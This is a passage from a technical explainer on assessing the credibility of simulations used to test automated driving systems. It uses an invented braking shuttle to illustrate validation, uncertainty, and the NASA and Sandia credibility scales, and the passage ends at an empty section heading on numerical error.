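# Assessing the Credibility of Simulations Used to Test AI-Based Autonomous Systems

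## What makes a simulation credible and what is being simulated

An automated driving system (ADS) is hardware and software that performs the whole driving task without a human driver while it is active. Developers build it for a limited set of conditions, such as certain streets, speeds and weather, called its operational design domain (ODD). Before it carries passengers, they have to show that it drives safely throughout that domain. They do most of this testing in simulation, where the driving software runs against computer models of the road, the traffic and often the vehicle itself. Makers of drones and other autonomous systems work in much the same way, and regulators now accept some simulated results as evidence for approval. But passing a test in simulation is useful evidence only if the real system would pass it too. Credibility is justified trust that a simulation's results are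 good enough for a stated use.

### Why developers test in simulation

Testing on public roads exposes other people to the failures developers are looking for, and it is slow. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl et al., 2026), a mapping of 235 studies, puts the distance needed to demonstrate a human-like fatality rate at hundreds of millions of kilometres.

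Test tracks are safer, but a day on one yields few results. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) describes tests of a self-driving Lincoln with a pedestrian dummy at a site in Concord, California. Eight people spent half a day setting up one scenario, in which the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian hesitates partway across the road. About 25 runs took another half day. The team had already run 1,294 variations of that crossing in a simulated copy of the site.

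*Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024), the European Commission's guidance on its approval rules for driverless vehicles, adds that engineers can repeat a simulated test identically and run it faster than real time. Exact repetition is hard to achieve, though. When Fremont and colleagues ran the same simulated test five times, the car followed five slightly different paths. The simulator was deterministic, so the variation came from the driving software or its connection to the simulator.

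### A shuttle braking for a pedestrian

Consider an invented driverless shuttle, with purely illustrative numbers. It travels at v = 8 m/s, about 29 km/h. It detects a pedestrian d = 14 m ahead, starts braking t = 0.5 s later and then decelerates at a = 4 m/s². It covers vt = 4 m before the brakes act and v²/(2a) = 8 m while they do, so the gap left at the end is

d − vt − v²/(2a) = 14 − 4 − 8 = 2.0 m.

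The intended use of a simulation is the decision or claim that its result has to support. For the shuttle, it might be the claim that the vehicle stops short of a pedestrian who steps out 14 m ahead. The quantity of interest is the simulated output that the decision depends on, which in this case is the gap.

### False confidence and false alarms

A simulator that is less demanding than reality hides failures of the real vehicle and gives its users what Lambertenghi and colleagues call false confidence. The opposite error is a false alarm, a simulated failure that does not happen in reality, and engineers can spend weeks investigating one.

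Both could easily happen with the shuttle. Suppose the real brakes decelerate it at only 3 m/s² on a wet road, while the simulator still assumes 4 m/s². The simulated shuttle stops 2 m short of the pedestrian, but the real one needs 14.7 m to stop and hits the pedestrian. Or suppose the simulator renders the pedestrian's coat so poorly that the software detects the pedestrian only at 11 m. The simulated shuttle needs 12 m to stop, so it hits the pedestrian, although the real one would have stopped in time.

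In track tests, Fremont and colleagues found that their simulations had produced both false alarms and missed hazards. They counted a run as unsafe if the centre of the car came within 2.5 m of the pedestrian. They ran two test cases that were unsafe in simulation four times each. Five of these eight runs were also unsafe on the track, including one collision, and the other three were safe. They also made 15 runs of cases that were safe in simulation, and 14 of these were safe on the track. In the remaining run, the car came within 1.94 m of the pedestrian, compared with 5.85 m in simulation.

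Two more runs of the same case gave 5.73 m and 6.36 m, close to the prediction, so that mismatch does not necessarily mean the simulator is badly wrong. Some of the scatter may come from the track equipment, since a person had to start the dummy by hand when a countdown ended. Comparing one simulated result with one real run therefore gives only weak evidence for or against the simulator, and eight runs are too few to estimate the false alarm rate reliably.

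Developers without a test track can still compare simulators with each other. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco, 2025) used three simulators common in research to search for roads on which lane-keeping software leaves its lane. On average, only 47% of the failures found with a single simulator recurred in the others. The rest are suspected false alarms, although the simulators that showed no failure could equally be the ones in error. Agreement between simulators does not prove that a real car would fail either, because simulators can share a mistake and the study involved no physical car.

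### The parts of a toolchain

A simulation toolchain is the set of models, software and hardware that produces a simulated test. Lambertenghi and colleagues divide the set-up for an ADS into six parts, and every number used to calculate the shuttle's stopping distance depends on at least one of them.

The scenario fixes the road layout, the light and the weather. The simulation then adds other road users, in this case a pedestrian with a set walking speed and a set moment of stepping out. A sensor model turns this virtual scene into the camera image or the cloud of laser reflections that the driving software would receive. Together these determine d, the distance at which the shuttle detects the pedestrian. Localisation is the shuttle's estimate of its own position and motion. A simulator can supply the true values, whereas a real satellite receiver makes errors. Fremont and colleagues list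 such errors among the possible reasons their track runs started from slightly different places.

The vehicle dynamics model converts a brake command into the deceleration a. Small omissions in this model affect how the simulated car moves. The simulated Lincoln turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator modelled a slight uphill slope imprecisely. The last component is the control software and the computer it runs on, which account for much of t. In the Concord experiment, the driving software ran on different hardware in the car and in the simulation, another possible source of mismatch. Such mismatches produce the reality gap, the difference between a simulated result and its real-world counterpart.

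### Open loop, closed loop and what is real in each test

In an open-loop test, engineers play recorded sensor data to the driving software and examine its output, which has no effect on the recording. This is a good way to find out whether the shuttle's software detects a pedestrian in real camera images, but it cannot show whether the shuttle stops, because the recorded vehicle drives on regardless of any brake command. In a closed-loop test, a brake command slows the simulated vehicle, and the next image shows the pedestrian from the vehicle's new position.

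Closed-loop tests differ in how much of the system is physical.

| Configuration | Real | Virtual | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-in-the-loop | Nothing; the driving logic is itself a model | Everything | Early errors in the design of the logic |
| Software-in-the-loop | The driving software | Onboard computer, vehicle, surroundings | Faults in the code and in its decisions |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | Software and onboard computer | Vehicle, surroundings | Delays, communication faults, hardware failures |
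| Vehicle-in-the-loop | Software, computer and vehicle | All or part of the surroundings | Real braking and steering, faults between components |

For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed practitioners at nine companies in six countries, and nearly all of them described some version of this ladder. They did not treat it as a strict sequence, because teams return to earlier stages when the software or the scenarios change and use different stages to obtain different evidence. For example, a software-only test can show how the shuttle responds to a pedestrian at a crossing but will not reveal a slow data link to the brakes.

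The labels are used less consistently than the table suggests. Ciuffo and colleagues put model-in-the-loop and software-in-the-loop in a single category, where the software is real. Lambertenghi and colleagues use "model-in-the-loop" only when the driving logic is still a model, and they warn that readers cannot tell from the names alone which components are real.

This matters most in vehicle-in-the-loop testing. When the shuttle is on rollers in a laboratory, engineers can send it a ready-made list of objects ("pedestrian, 14 m ahead"), which bypasses both the sensors and the software that interprets their data. They can also feed in raw sensor data, which exercises that software but not the sensors, or stimulate the physical sensors with artificial signals, which exercises both. On a proving ground, engineers usually use the object list, according to Ciuffo and colleagues. The shuttle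 then brakes on real tarmac for a virtual pedestrian, so the test provides excellent evidence about a but none about d.

### Verification, validation and uncertainty

Verification is checking that the toolchain correctly implements and solves its models. For the shuttle, that includes checking that the code squares v and that nobody has entered a speed in km/h where the formula uses m/s. Verification involves no comparison with a real shuttle, so a program can pass it even if its equations describe the shuttle wrongly.

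Validation measures how well the toolchain represents reality. NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) and the European guidance define it in nearly identical terms, and both require engineers to judge accuracy for the intended use. Engineers compare the simulation with a trusted source, called the referent. The referent is usually a set of measurements from the real system, but NASA also allows data from a similar system or a more detailed simulation.

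Calibration means adjusting a model's parameters until its outputs match measurements. It is legitimate and often necessary, but the resulting match is not independent evidence that the model is accurate. Suppose the shuttle's developers measure a gap of 2.0 m at 8 m/s and tune their model to it. A delay of 0.5 s with a deceleration of 4 m/s² fits, and so does a delay of 0.75 s with 5.33 m/s². The developers cannot tell from this measurement which pair is right, but the two pairs give different results in other conditions. At 10 m/s and a detection distance of 20 m, the first gives a gap of 2.5 m and the second 3.1 m.

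A simulation's validation domain is the set of conditions in which engineers have compared it with a referent, and its application domain is the set in which they intend to use it. Where the application domain extends beyond the validation domain, engineers depend on the simulation's predictive capability, which is its ability to predict what happens in untested conditions with a stated uncertainty.

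In the handbook that accompanies its standard, NASA (2026) describes uncertainty quantification as identifying the relevant sources of uncertainty and putting numbers on them in both the inputs and the outputs. This includes uncertainty in the physical experiments and in the comparison between experiment and simulation, so an imprecise distance sensor on the test track also counts as a source.

Some of the uncertainty is aleatory, meaning natural variation that more knowledge does not remove. Pedestrians step out at different moments, and grip changes from one patch of road to the next. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. If nobody has measured how the shuttle brakes with a full load of passengers, a day of tests would reduce this uncertainty. Model-form uncertainty is also epistemic, and arises when a model's structure or assumptions are wrong or incomplete. For example,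 the stopping formula assumes that the shuttle decelerates at the full 4 m/s² immediately, but real brakes take time to build up force. Changing the value of *a* does not remove that assumption.

A developer can reduce epistemic uncertainty by taking more measurements, but has to handle natural variation by giving the shuttle a larger margin or changing how it operates, such as by lowering its speed.

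### Credibility, fidelity and realism

Fidelity is how accurately a model represents selected properties of the real system. Realism is a broader resemblance to real scenes or behaviour. A simulation can be high in one and low in the other. For example, a simulated street may look like a photograph but misrepresent how a pedestrian's coat reflects laser pulses. A simulation that shows the street as grey boxes may still model the vehicle's brakes very accurately.

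A simulation is credible if people are justified in trusting its results. NASA's standard defines credibility as the quality that elicits belief or trust, which is slightly too broad because a polished animation can also elicit unjustified trust. In *A study on the transformation of virtual validation methods*, Freyer and Düser (2023) argue that whether trust is justified depends on how well the model matches reality, as well as on the development process, the skills of the people involved and the traceability of models, parameters and results.

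A single engineer used to build a simulation model, run it and interpret the output, and so knew where the model was weak. Now separate specialists build the sub-models, other people join them together, and still others run them on a computing cluster. Knowledge of the weak points gets lost between them unless somebody writes it down.

Ciuffo and colleagues reach a similar position from the regulator's side. Real-world data for validation are hard to obtain and cover a limited range, and there are too many possible toolchains for a regulator to set a numerical pass mark for each. The European guidance therefore also covers how a manufacturer manages its toolchain, describes its models and assumptions, and verifies its software. Good records cannot correct a wrong brake model, but they are most useful where measurements are scarce, because an assessor can use them to trace a result back to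 its assumptions.

A simulation's credibility always depends on its intended use, because the properties that matter change with the question. Calling a simulator "validated" is therefore incomplete without naming the use. In Song and colleagues' interviews, practitioners regarded fidelity as dependent on use, so a simulator that is adequate for testing planning and control may be unfit for testing perception. Freyer and Düser make the same point about the virtual surroundings. Perception tests need detailed objects with the right physical properties, while a graphically simple world may be enough for testing strategic planning if the traffic behaves plausibly. A shuttle simulation that works from object lists can be credible for the claim that the shuttle stops in time if it detects the pedestrian at 14 m, but it provides no evidence that the shuttle detects the pedestrian at that distance.

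### When the system under test contains neural networks

With a conventional brake model, engineers know from physics that they need to get mass, tyre grip and brake force right. Small errors in these properties tend to have small effects. If the real deceleration is 5% lower than simulated, the shuttle's gap shrinks by about 0.4 m.

Most driving systems now use neural networks to interpret sensor data, and these networks learn their own cues from examples. A network may react to the texture of a road surface or the edge of a shadow, even though no physical model treats these details as important. A small change in such a detail can change a decision from "pedestrian" to "no pedestrian". Lambertenghi and colleagues compare a real camera recording with a similar simulation and mark differences in image appearance, road markings, the vehicle model and the depiction of road users. Nobody can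 tell by looking which of these differences would change the driving system's behaviour.

Sorokin and colleagues show that the choice of simulator can determine whether a system passes a test. They tested one lane-keeping network on the same 70-metre road, with three curves, in three simulators. The network stayed in its lane in one simulator and left it in the other two. The experiment does not isolate the network's sensitivity to differences in the images, because the physics also differed between the simulators and timing faults or bugs may have contributed.

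The consequences of a flipped decision are large. In the one collision at Concord, the perception software failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. If the invented shuttle lost one second in the same way, it would have only 2 m left to brake and would hit the pedestrian at about 6.9 m/s, down from 8 m/s.

The network in the simulator may also differ slightly from the one in the vehicle. One of Song and colleagues' interviewees explained that developers convert and compress a trained network to fit the vehicle's limited computer, and that it may behave differently afterwards. A software-in-the-loop test of the original network would miss any failure that the conversion introduced.

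## Deciding how much credibility is needed and scoring it

No simulation matches reality in every respect, so a developer has to decide how close the match must be. That depends on the decision the simulation supports and the harm a wrong result could do. Once the developer knows how much credibility the decision needs, they can use a scoring scale to find where the toolchain falls short. The two main scales come from NASA and Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory.

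### Writing down the intended use

In its handbook, NASA advises engineers to write a short statement of intended use at the very start and to revise it as the model develops. It should cover what the simulation does, which parts of the real system it represents and in which conditions. Engineers can make it clearer by adding cases in which nobody should use the simulation. For the invented shuttle, the statement might read:

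> The simulation predicts whether the shuttle stops short of an adult pedestrian who steps out 14 m ahead. The shuttle travels at up to 8 m/s on dry, level asphalt in daylight, with any load from empty to full. The quantity of interest is the distance in metres between the front bumper and the pedestrian when the shuttle has stopped. The results are not intended for wet roads, slopes or darkness.

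The statement "the simulation shows that the shuttle brakes safely" is too vague to test. From the longer version, an engineer can see that track runs with a full load are relevant and a realistic night scene is unnecessary.

People often want to reuse a model for a purpose other than its original one. NASA therefore separates the intended use from the permissible use, which the developers define once verification and validation have shown what the model can do. If a city asks for results on a steep street, for example, the team has to compare this proposed use with the permissible one before running the simulation. When the request exceeds the permissible use, the team can narrow it or go ahead at its own risk. If the team goes ahead, NASA wants a warning attached to the results that states which limit was exceeded, by how much and with what likely effect.

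### Ranking the phenomena that matter

The next step is to work out which parts of reality the model has to get right. Engineers often use a Phenomena Identification and Ranking Table (PIRT) for this. *V&V Credibility* (Beghini and Mullins, 2019), a set of Sandia training slides, describes how to make one. Experts list the physical phenomena involved and rank them by how much each affects one quantity of interest. They then judge whether the equations, code, validation evidence and parameter values for each phenomenon are adequate for the intended use.

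The stopping formula gives a first estimate of the ranking for the shuttle, whose gap is 2.0 m. Detecting the pedestrian at a distance 10% shorter than assumed reduces the gap by 1.4 m. A 10% lower deceleration reduces it by 0.9 m, and a 10% longer delay reduces it by 0.4 m. A 10% higher speed eliminates it.

The formula cannot rank anything it leaves out, though. If the brakes take 0.3 s to build up steadily to full force, the shuttle travels about 1.2 m further, which is more than it loses to the 10% error in deceleration. Somebody who knows brakes has to put that on the list. A PIRT for the shuttle might look like this, with invented ratings:

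| Phenomenon | Importance for the gap | Equations | Code | Validation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection of the pedestrian | High | Low | Medium | Low | Low |
| Tyre grip and full braking force | High | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Build-up of brake force | High | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Delay in software and computer | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | Medium |
| Air resistance | Low | Low | Low | Low | Low |

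The model handles air resistance badly, but the team doesn't need to fix that, because air barely slows the shuttle at 8 m/s. The build-up of brake force is just as badly modelled and matters a great deal, so the team should work on it early.

The ranking holds for only one quantity of interest. If that quantity were how hard the braking throws a standing passenger forward, detection distance would rank lower. A PIRT also depends on experts thinking of the right phenomena, which is a weakness when the driving software contains a neural network.

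### How influence and consequence set the required rigour

NASA's standard uses two scales to rate how critical a simulation is. One is influence, the weight the simulation carries in the decision given the other evidence. At level 5, the simulation is the only evidence. At level 3, the decision might also rest on limited tests of the real system and ample tests of a similar one. At level 1, the decision rests on ample tests of the real system.

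Consequence runs from I to V and covers equipment, schedule and cost as well as people. For people, an error that leads to first aid is level II, a minor injury is III, a severe injury is IV, and permanent disability or death is V. The two ratings together give a colour:

| Influence | I Negligible | II Minor | III Moderate | IV Significant | V Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Controlling | Green | Yellow | Red | Red | Red |
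| 4 Significant | Green | Yellow | Yellow | Red | Red |
| 3 Moderate | Green | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow | Red |
| 2 Minor | Green | Green | Green | Yellow | Yellow |
| 1 Negligible | Green | Green | Green | Green | Yellow |

A simulation in a red box is a clear candidate for meeting all 43 requirements of the standard. In a yellow box, project managers and NASA's technical authority, which oversees engineering standards, decide together. In a green box, there is no pressing reason to apply the standard.

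If the shuttle's simulation is wrong, the shuttle may kill somebody, so the consequence is V (catastrophic). If the developer has never braked the real shuttle and has neither data from a similar vehicle nor a second model, the simulation's influence is 5 and the box is red. If the developer then obtains ample test data from a similar shuttle and makes a few track runs with its own, influence drops to 3, but the box is still red. The box turns yellow only when the decision is based mostly on tests of the real shuttle, and it never turns green because the catastrophic column has no green box.

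The developer might also use the same toolchain for less serious decisions, such as choosing which scenarios to run first on the track. A poor choice there wastes a little track time, which is a minor consequence, so the box is yellow even at influence 5.

The influence table describes amounts of test data as "limited", "some" or "ample" without giving numbers, so assessors can disagree. One might call ten track runs "limited" and put the shuttle at influence 3, in red, while another might call them "some" and put it at 2, in yellow. NASA expects projects to adapt the matrix and set their own boundaries between the consequence levels, so a developer should do this before anyone knows which result would suit the project.

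ASME V&V 40, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' standard for medical device models, adapts several concepts from the NASA standard, according to NASA's handbook. Its users define a question and a context of use, combine influence and consequence into a "model risk", and set a goal for each credibility factor in proportion to that risk. They write their own gradations of effort for each factor, whereas NASA provides set levels. Custom gradations can fit a problem better, but they make projects harder to compare. The European guidance on driverless vehicles reuses the NASA and Sandia scales, and rotorcraft engineers link rigour to levels of certification credit.

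### The NASA scale

The space shuttle *Columbia* broke up on re-entry in 2003, killing its crew of seven. Investigators found that during the flight, engineers had assessed a foam strike with a model whose test data covered much smaller pieces of debris. A 2004 review of what the accident meant for the whole agency led NASA to write its standard for models and simulations, which it first issued in full in 2008.

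The 2024 revision has two assessments. The first uses five factors to describe the capability of the model when its developers release it: data pedigree, verification, validation, technical review and process management. The second uses six factors to describe a particular set of results: use assessment, input pedigree, uncertainty characterisation, robustness, and again technical review and process management. NASA separated the assessments because some teams only build a model and others only use one.

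Each factor has a level from 0 to 4, and level 0 always means insufficient evidence. Three pairs of factors have near-identical definitions, so they share rows here:

| Factor | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data pedigree; input pedigree | Some data traceable to informal records | Most data traceable to formal records, with estimated uncertainties | All data traceable to a representative source; significant data accurate enough | All data traceable to the real system and accurate enough |
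| Verification | Informal checks | Documented checks; most important errors within limits | Rigorous checks of the whole model; all important errors within limits | Reliable checks of the whole model; all errors within limits |
| Validation | Sound concept, no measurements needed | Agreement with a representative system for some important outputs | Agreement with the real system in a representative environment, across much of its operating range | Agreement with the real system in its operating environment, for all outputs and the full range |
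| Technical review (development; use) | Informal, internal | Formal, internal | Independent | Independent, and reviewers reproduce the outcomes |
| Process management (development; use) | Informal process | Approved, documented process | Measured compliance | Measurements lead to improvements |
| Use assessment | Suitable type of model, but first use or very different from earlier uses | Within the model's limits; moderately different from earlier uses | Within the verified range; slightly different | Within the validation domain; nearly identical |
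| Uncertainty characterisation | Sources described in words | Most sources quantified and classified; simplified effect on outputs | All known sources carried through to most outputs | Statistical analysis of all outputs |
| Robustness | Sensitivities guessed from similar problems | Known for under 20% of inputs and parameters | Known for 20–50% | Known for over 50%, including the most sensitive |

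A team reaches a level only if it meets every condition for that level. Even a 3 for use assessment requires only that the new use lie within the range the team has verified, so nobody may have compared the model with reality under those conditions.

Level 4 for validation is normally unattainable before a system enters service because it requires measurements in the real operating environment. NASA says in its handbook that the same is true of spacecraft that have not yet flown, and that its engineers rely on models more than most industries do because many of its missions are one of a kind and hard to test. A shuttle developer can usually test the real vehicle on a track, and so has less excuse for a low validation level.

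### The Sandia scale

Sandia's scale is the Predictive Capability Maturity Model (PCMM). Oberkampf, Pilch and Trucano designed it for large programs that solve differential equations, such as those that predict the safety of nuclear systems, and described it in *Predictive Capability Maturity Model for Computational Modeling and Simulation* (2007). They had heard colleagues defend a simulation by citing its detailed physics or the reputation of the scientist who ran it, and they thought neither was enough.

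The PCMM has six elements:

| Element | Level 0 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Representation and geometric fidelity | Little or no detail of the system's shape | Every component as built, down to gaps and fasteners |
| Physics and material model fidelity | Unknown or purely statistical models | Physics-based models that need minimal calibration |
| Code verification | Minimal software testing | Tests of all important algorithms against known solutions |
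| Solution verification | Unknown or large numerical errors | Small numerical errors in all important outputs; other people reproduce important runs |
| Model validation | Few or no comparisons with measurements | Comparisons for all important outputs in directly relevant conditions |
| Uncertainty quantification and sensitivity analysis | Single runs with fixed inputs | Separate treatment of aleatory and epistemic uncertainty; comprehensive sensitivity analysis |

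At level 0 the team relies on its own judgement. Level 1 involves some informal assessment, and level 2 some formal assessment with some peer review. Level 3 requires formal assessment throughout and independent peer review. Level 0 suits early scoping studies, level 1 supports design, and level 3 is for certification decisions that rely on simulation.

Unlike NASA, they allow fractional scores, because they found that teams often met only some of the conditions for a level. They also cap the scores for validation and uncertainty quantification at two levels above the lower of the two verification scores. Unless numerical errors are small, a comparison with measurements can't separate errors in the physics from errors in the computation. The cap is lenient, though, since a team that reaches level 1 on both kinds of verification can still score 3 for validation.

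Sandia has revised the PCMM several times. Hills, Witkowski and colleagues (2013), in *Development of a Fourth Generation Predictive Capability Maturity Model*, report that the second generation split the elements into sub-elements and the third put more weight on the quality of the evidence. Their version has nine elements, with additions covering how well the team understands the customer's requirements and how good the experimental data are. Before starting, a team must have a PIRT and some sign that the simulation agrees with reality. They also renamed "maturity levels" simply "levels", because the old name suggested a grade. They recommended freezing this version for several years, but the tool that Beghini and Mullins presented in 2019 has the original six elements.

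### Scoring part of the shuttle toolchain

Suppose the shuttle's developer scores the braking part of its toolchain on six of the NASA factors. The levels below are invented. In practice, managers and the technical authority choose the target levels together, and no formula derives them from a red box in the matrix.

| Factor | Target | Achieved | Gap | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data pedigree | 3 | 2 | 1 | Most brake data come from the supplier's documents, with estimated uncertainties |
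| Verification | 3 | 3 | 0 | Rigorous tests cover the whole braking model, and all important errors are within limits |
| Validation | 3 | 2 | 1 | Track runs agree with the model, but only for an empty shuttle |
| Use assessment | 3 | 1 | 2 | This is the toolchain's first use |
| Input pedigree | 3 | 3 | 0 | The team can trace all inputs to measurements and has checked the significant ones |
| Uncertainty characterisation | 3 | 1 | 2 | The team has listed brake wear and tyre temperature as sources but has not quantified them |

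The reasons behind the scores are more useful than the numbers. A few days of track runs with a loaded shuttle might close the validation gap and would also supply data on uncertainty. More work can't close the gap in use assessment, because a new toolchain has no earlier uses to compare with. The developer has to explain that gap to whoever makes the decision.

NASA advises teams to report the achieved levels in a table or chart, with the targets if they have set any. The report should also summarise the evidence and state the assessors' role in the work being assessed. Sandia's version adds colours, with green for meeting the target, yellow for a shortfall of up to one level, pink for up to two and red for up to three.

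The six achieved levels in the table average 2.0. If the developer raised verification and input pedigree, which already meet their targets, from 3 to 4, the average would rise to 2.3, but the uncertainty of the result would be as poorly known as before. NASA tells users not to combine factors. Oberkampf and colleagues compare averaging to calculating a chain's breaking strength from the average strength of its links.

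They also knew that managers would ask for a single number anyway, so as a fallback they suggest reporting the minimum, average and maximum together. In their example, four subsystems with six scores each give 0.0, 1.1 and 2.0, and the zero should prompt a manager to ask what went wrong. The full table still has to accompany these three numbers because they do not identify the weak element.

### Maturity is not accuracy

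Oberkampf and colleagues noticed that people often took a rising score to mean that the predictions had improved. They give the example of a team that starts to include variation in the strength of welded joints. The team's score for uncertainty quantification rises from 0 to 1, and the decision maker learns how much the result could vary, but the accuracy of the predictions does not change.

The PCMM's validation element scores how thorough and relevant the comparison with test data is, rather than how accurate the model is. Suppose one developer carefully compares its shuttle model with track runs and finds that the predicted gap is wrong by 0.1 m, while another does equally careful work and finds an error of 1.5 m. Both can earn level 3. Solution verification is an exception, since its higher levels require small numerical errors.

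NASA's scale requires some accuracy from level 2 upwards, where the model has to compare favourably with measurements by criteria that the project sets. At a minimum, the uncertainty ranges around the simulated and measured averages must overlap, which is easy to satisfy. A simulated gap of 2.0 ± 1.5 m overlaps with a measured gap of 0.6 ± 0.2 m, although the averages differ by 1.4 m. A project that needs closer agreement has to set a stricter criterion.

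The PCMM's developers at Sandia reply that they never meant it to show whether a prediction is good enough. They treat it as one input to a decision, alongside the predicted performance, the required performance and the uncertainty in both. Beghini and Mullins likewise warn that completing every planned activity does not make a simulation 100% credible. A report on the shuttle should therefore give the measured error in metres next to the levels.

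### Agreement between assessors

NASA chose its factors partly because it thought people could assess them objectively. But according to the same standard, scoring the technical reviews "may require considerable judgement". Both scales also use many words, such as "rigorous", "sufficient" and "important", that two competent people can interpret differently.

Hills and colleagues reviewed several years of PCMM assessments at Sandia and found that teams differed considerably in how they did the assessments, how they interpreted the descriptions and what they thought the purpose was. Sometimes one analyst filled in the table quickly. In other cases, a group of analysts, developers and experimentalists debated over several meetings until they reached a consensus. Even specialists in verification and validation found some descriptions ambiguous. Opinions on the value of the exercise ranged from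 "I learned a lot" to "this was a waste of my time".

This is good evidence of inconsistent practice, but it comes from the recollections of people who had run or reviewed assessments. It does not show how much two teams' scores would differ if they assessed the same simulation independently, which a regulator comparing two manufacturers would want to know.

Hills and colleagues responded by rewriting the descriptions and specifying that the assessment should include an analyst, a developer, an experimentalist, the customer and somebody trained in the PCMM. They tried the revised process on four Sandia applications. When a team cannot agree on a level, the revised chart shows the lowest, middle and highest scores. This is a sensible change because the decision maker can see from a wide spread that the evidence is open to interpretation.

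Scoring can also involve a conflict of interest, because Oberkampf and colleagues want people with detailed knowledge of an element to score it, and those people have usually done the work themselves. Independent review at the higher levels reduces the problem. At lower levels a developer may be scoring its own work, so an outsider should look at the evidence before relying on the score.

Defenders of the scales still expect experts to use judgement. In *I Don’t Wanna Grow Up...Stuck at Predictive Capability Maturity Model Level Zero*, Kelly, Rider and colleagues proposed using the PCMM for simulators of computer hardware. They thought few of these simulators made predictions that could be defended. They argue that a modelling team tends to concentrate on its own speciality and neglect the rest. For example, a team might calibrate one subsystem very well but never examine the uncertainty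 of the result. The PCMM requires the team to consider every element and provide evidence for each. A decision maker can then see what evidence the experts based their judgement on.

### Scoring learned models

In the PCMM's element for physics and material models, a purely statistical model is at level 0, and level 3 requires physics-based models throughout. A neural network trained on recordings of real pedestrians to imitate them would therefore score 0, even if it predicted new recordings better than any alternative.

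Oberkampf and colleagues had a good reason for the ranking. Engineers have some grounds for trusting a model outside the tested conditions if it rests on well-understood physics, but little reason to trust a statistical fit beyond its data. A model that needs recalibrating after every small design change is also a poor basis for prediction. The ranking works well for models of brakes but badly for models of pedestrians, because no accepted equations describe when a person will step off a kerb. A hand-written rule for that would not be more trustworthy just because it was not learned from data.

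The later versions are easier to apply to learned models. Hills and colleagues moved the physics element into validation. The tool that Beghini and Mullins presented makes it a separate element again, but a team could assess a learned pedestrian model on all four of its sub-elements: coverage of the phenomena in the PIRT, measured accuracy, whether the model is interpolating or extrapolating, and technical review.

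NASA's 2026 handbook adds a section on AI models. It distinguishes between AI that is the simulation itself, AI that produces inputs for it, and AI that automates some of the work around it. The standard applies in full where the AI predicts how the real system will respond. It applies less to chatbots, image generators or note-taking tools that support the work, although it does cover a transcription tool if the exact wording of a test record matters. AI that analyses the simulation's output, for instance by sorting runs into clusters, also needs a check for its effect on credibility.

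NASA's general advice is to treat an AI model much like any other statistical model. The team should document where the training data came from and what assumptions they contain, explain how it built and trained the model, and test the model on data that played no part in training. NASA regards the choice and preparation of data as perhaps the most important evidence, and suggests that a team show:

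- that it has enough data to fit every parameter to the confidence the application needs
- that the data include abnormal conditions as well as normal ones
- that it has looked for coincidental patterns in the data
- that the data are not so clean that the model fails on noisy real inputs.

For a learned pedestrian model, the second point would mean including people who run, stumble or turn back, and the third might mean checking that the model has not linked stepping out with one street corner. The first point is hard to apply literally because large neural networks often have more parameters than training examples and can still predict well. Good results on independent data are therefore more convincing than a count of parameters. NASA also wants evidence that the network is neither too simple to capture the range of real responses nor so complex that it picks up meaningless patterns.

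Some of this evidence may be unavailable. Companies that publish a model's parameters often keep its training data private, which NASA acknowledges can make the model difficult or impossible to evaluate. A shuttle developer that buys a learned traffic simulator may be unable to score above level 0 or 1 for data pedigree, so it should ask about the training data before signing the contract.

Developers also train neural networks to imitate slower simulations. When these surrogate models support critical decisions, NASA applies the same credibility assessment to them as to any other model. It also points out that a surrogate inherits all the assumptions of the simulation it copies. If the original brake model applies full deceleration from the first instant, the surrogate will too, and it will add errors of its own.

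All three of NASA's roles concern AI that helps produce or interpret a simulation. The shuttle's perception network is instead part of the system under test. When the developer runs the real network in the toolchain, its mistakes are findings about the shuttle and should not be recorded as a low credibility score. The models that need scoring are those that supply its inputs, such as a learned generator of camera images.

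## Checking the software and the numerical errors

Verification has two parts. Code verification looks for mistakes in the software, and solution verification estimates the numerical error in a particular result, such as the shuttle's gap.

### Testing the code

Some code verification is ordinary software testing. A unit test checks one small piece of code, such as the function that converts km/h to m/s. Regression testing repeats the earlier tests after every change, in case a new tyre model, for example, has caused an error in the braking code. Ciuffo and colleagues also list checks for memory leaks and tests that run every branch of the code.

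A program can pass all of these and still solve its equations inaccurately. To find that out, a tester needs a problem with a known answer. Braking from 8 m/s at a constant 4 m/s², the shuttle should stop in exactly 8 m. A simple program might move it forward in each time step at the speed it had when the step began. Because the shuttle is slowing down, the program always moves it slightly too far:

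| Time step | Simulated braking distance | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 50 ms | 8.20 m | 0.20 m |
| 25 ms | 8.10 m | 0.10 m |
| 12.5 ms | 8.05 m | 0.05 m |

Halving the step halves the error, as theory predicts for this first-order method. With a second-order method, the error should fall to a quarter. An order-of-accuracy test compares the rate at which the error shrinks with the predicted rate, and it can expose mistakes that a single comparison would miss. For example, an error of 0.20 m might look tolerable, but if it stayed at 0.20 m as the step shrank, the code would contain a bug.

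Realistic models rarely have a known answer, so testers manufacture one. Suppose the brake model gives a deceleration f(v, t) that depends on speed and time, and the program solves dv/dt = −f(v, t). The tester picks a convenient answer, say v = 8 − t², whose rate of change is −2t. They then add a correction term to the right-hand side:

s(t) = f(8 − t², t) − 2t.

The chosen speed solves the modified equation exactly, and the program should reproduce it with an error that shrinks at the predicted rate. No real shuttle brakes like this, but the test only concerns the mathematics.

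The simulator's supplier usually does code verification, since the tests do not depend on the shuttle and some of them need the source code. Under the European guidance, a manufacturer applying for approval must still obtain evidence that the supplier did this verification. An ordinary test suite may not be enough; Oberkampf and colleagues complained in 2007 that software engineers had shown little interest in developing numerical tests. If the supplier has no evidence of verification, the developer can at least run the 8 m braking test, which does not require the source code.

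### Estimating the numerical error in a result

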